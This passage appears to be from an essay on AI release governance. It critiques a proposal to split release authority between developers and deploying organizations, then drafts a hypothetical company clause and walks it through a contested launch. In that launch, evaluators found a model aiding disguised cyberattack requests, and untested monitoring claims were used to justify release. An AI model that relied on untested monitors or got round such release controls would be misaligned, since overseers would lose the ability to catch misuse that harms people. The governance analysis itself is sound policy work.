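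Wang still accepts that a developer may be the only one able to detect some biological or cyber dangers, and that the developer should decide whether to release a model at all. Where both kinds of danger matter, both sides would have to agree.

Wang compares the two approaches on six criteria. The organization using the model scores higher on five, and the developer scores higher on the sixth, spotting dangers in the most advanced models. These scores are Wang's own judgements, and Wang also promotes a related product idea, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, which attaches approvals and evidence to each action an agent takes. Wang acknowledges that this connection could bias the paper's conclusions.

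The argument is convincing for ordinary business decisions but less so for releases. A hospital has good reason to be careful with its own agent, because it suffers if the agent leaks a file. A criminal who uses a model to attack that hospital is also deciding how to use the model, but he wants to cause harm. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so dividing authority between developer and user would have changed nothing.

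Wang's proposal therefore adds a second decision owner without removing the first. A developer could clarify the division by stating, when releasing a model, which dangers it expects customers to control.

### A sample decision clause

A company could adopt the following hypothetical clause, which would fit on about a page.

1. This clause covers every decision to give a new or substantially changed frontier model to anyone outside the team testing it, including staff, selected customers and the public. Each wider group needs a new decision.
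2. The head of evaluations sends a dated safety report to the review group and the chief technology officer. Nobody may open access before they receive it.
3. The chief technology officer owns the decision. If she is absent, the chief scientist owns it. The company publishes both names.
4. The review group gives written advice within five working days of receiving the report. The owner decides within five working days after that. If the group misses its deadline, the owner may decide without it but must treat its silence as an objection.
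5. The model waits until the owner signs an approval. The release software must not open access without one.
6. If the owner approves a release despite an objection, she sends her reasons to the board's safety committee that day, and the model keeps waiting. The committee allows or refuses the release within three working days, by a majority of all its members. If neither side has a majority, the chair decides within two more working days. If the chair doesn't decide, the model waits.
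7. The committee can stop or withdraw a model at any time by the same majority. Nobody can order a release that the owner has refused. The chief executive can't dismiss the owner or a reviewer during a dispute without the committee's consent.
8. Before access opens, the owner records the evidence, the advice, her decision, her reasons and how the company could withdraw the model. Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary that includes any override. It gives a reason and an end date for anything it withholds.
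9. The owner alone may approve an update that only reduces a danger in a model already in use. She must tell the committee within one working day.
10. Only the committee can amend this clause. No amendment applies to a model that already has a safety report.

### The clause in a contested release

In the earlier example, a developer planned to launch a model at 9:00 on Friday. On Monday, reviewers found that it helped with about one in twelve disguised requests for a cyberattack, and engineers needed two weeks to fix this.

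Suppose the head of evaluations sends her report on Monday and the review group objects the same day. The chief technology officer could agree to wait, but on Thursday she approves the launch because she believes the company's monitoring will catch attackers. She sends her reasons to the safety committee. Nothing happens at 9:00 on Friday because the objection is still open.

One of the committee's five members is away, and on Tuesday the other four split two to two. Neither side has the three votes it needs, so the chair must decide by Thursday, and it no longer matters whether the motion was to launch or to postpone. He asks for the test results behind the claim about monitoring, learns that nobody has tested the monitoring on disguised requests, and refuses the release.

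By then the engineers have almost finished the fix, which they started on Monday of the previous week. The new version needs its own report, but if the reviewers are satisfied, the chief technology officer can sign on the day she receives their advice. The launch is roughly two weeks late.

A dispute under this clause can take at most 15 working days from the report to the chair's decision. A company that finishes its report three weeks before a planned launch could therefore resolve any dispute without delaying the launch, unless the chair decides against release.

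If the chair had allowed the launch and someone had then used the model to attack a hospital, investigators would know whom to question. They could also check whether the claim about monitoring was reasonable when the chief technology officer made it.

The clause would not protect against a danger that the tests had missed. The company could also ignore the clause, as it could any of its own policies, unless it gave an outsider the right to enforce it. OpenAI gave California this kind of right by signing an agreement that the state can enforce in court.
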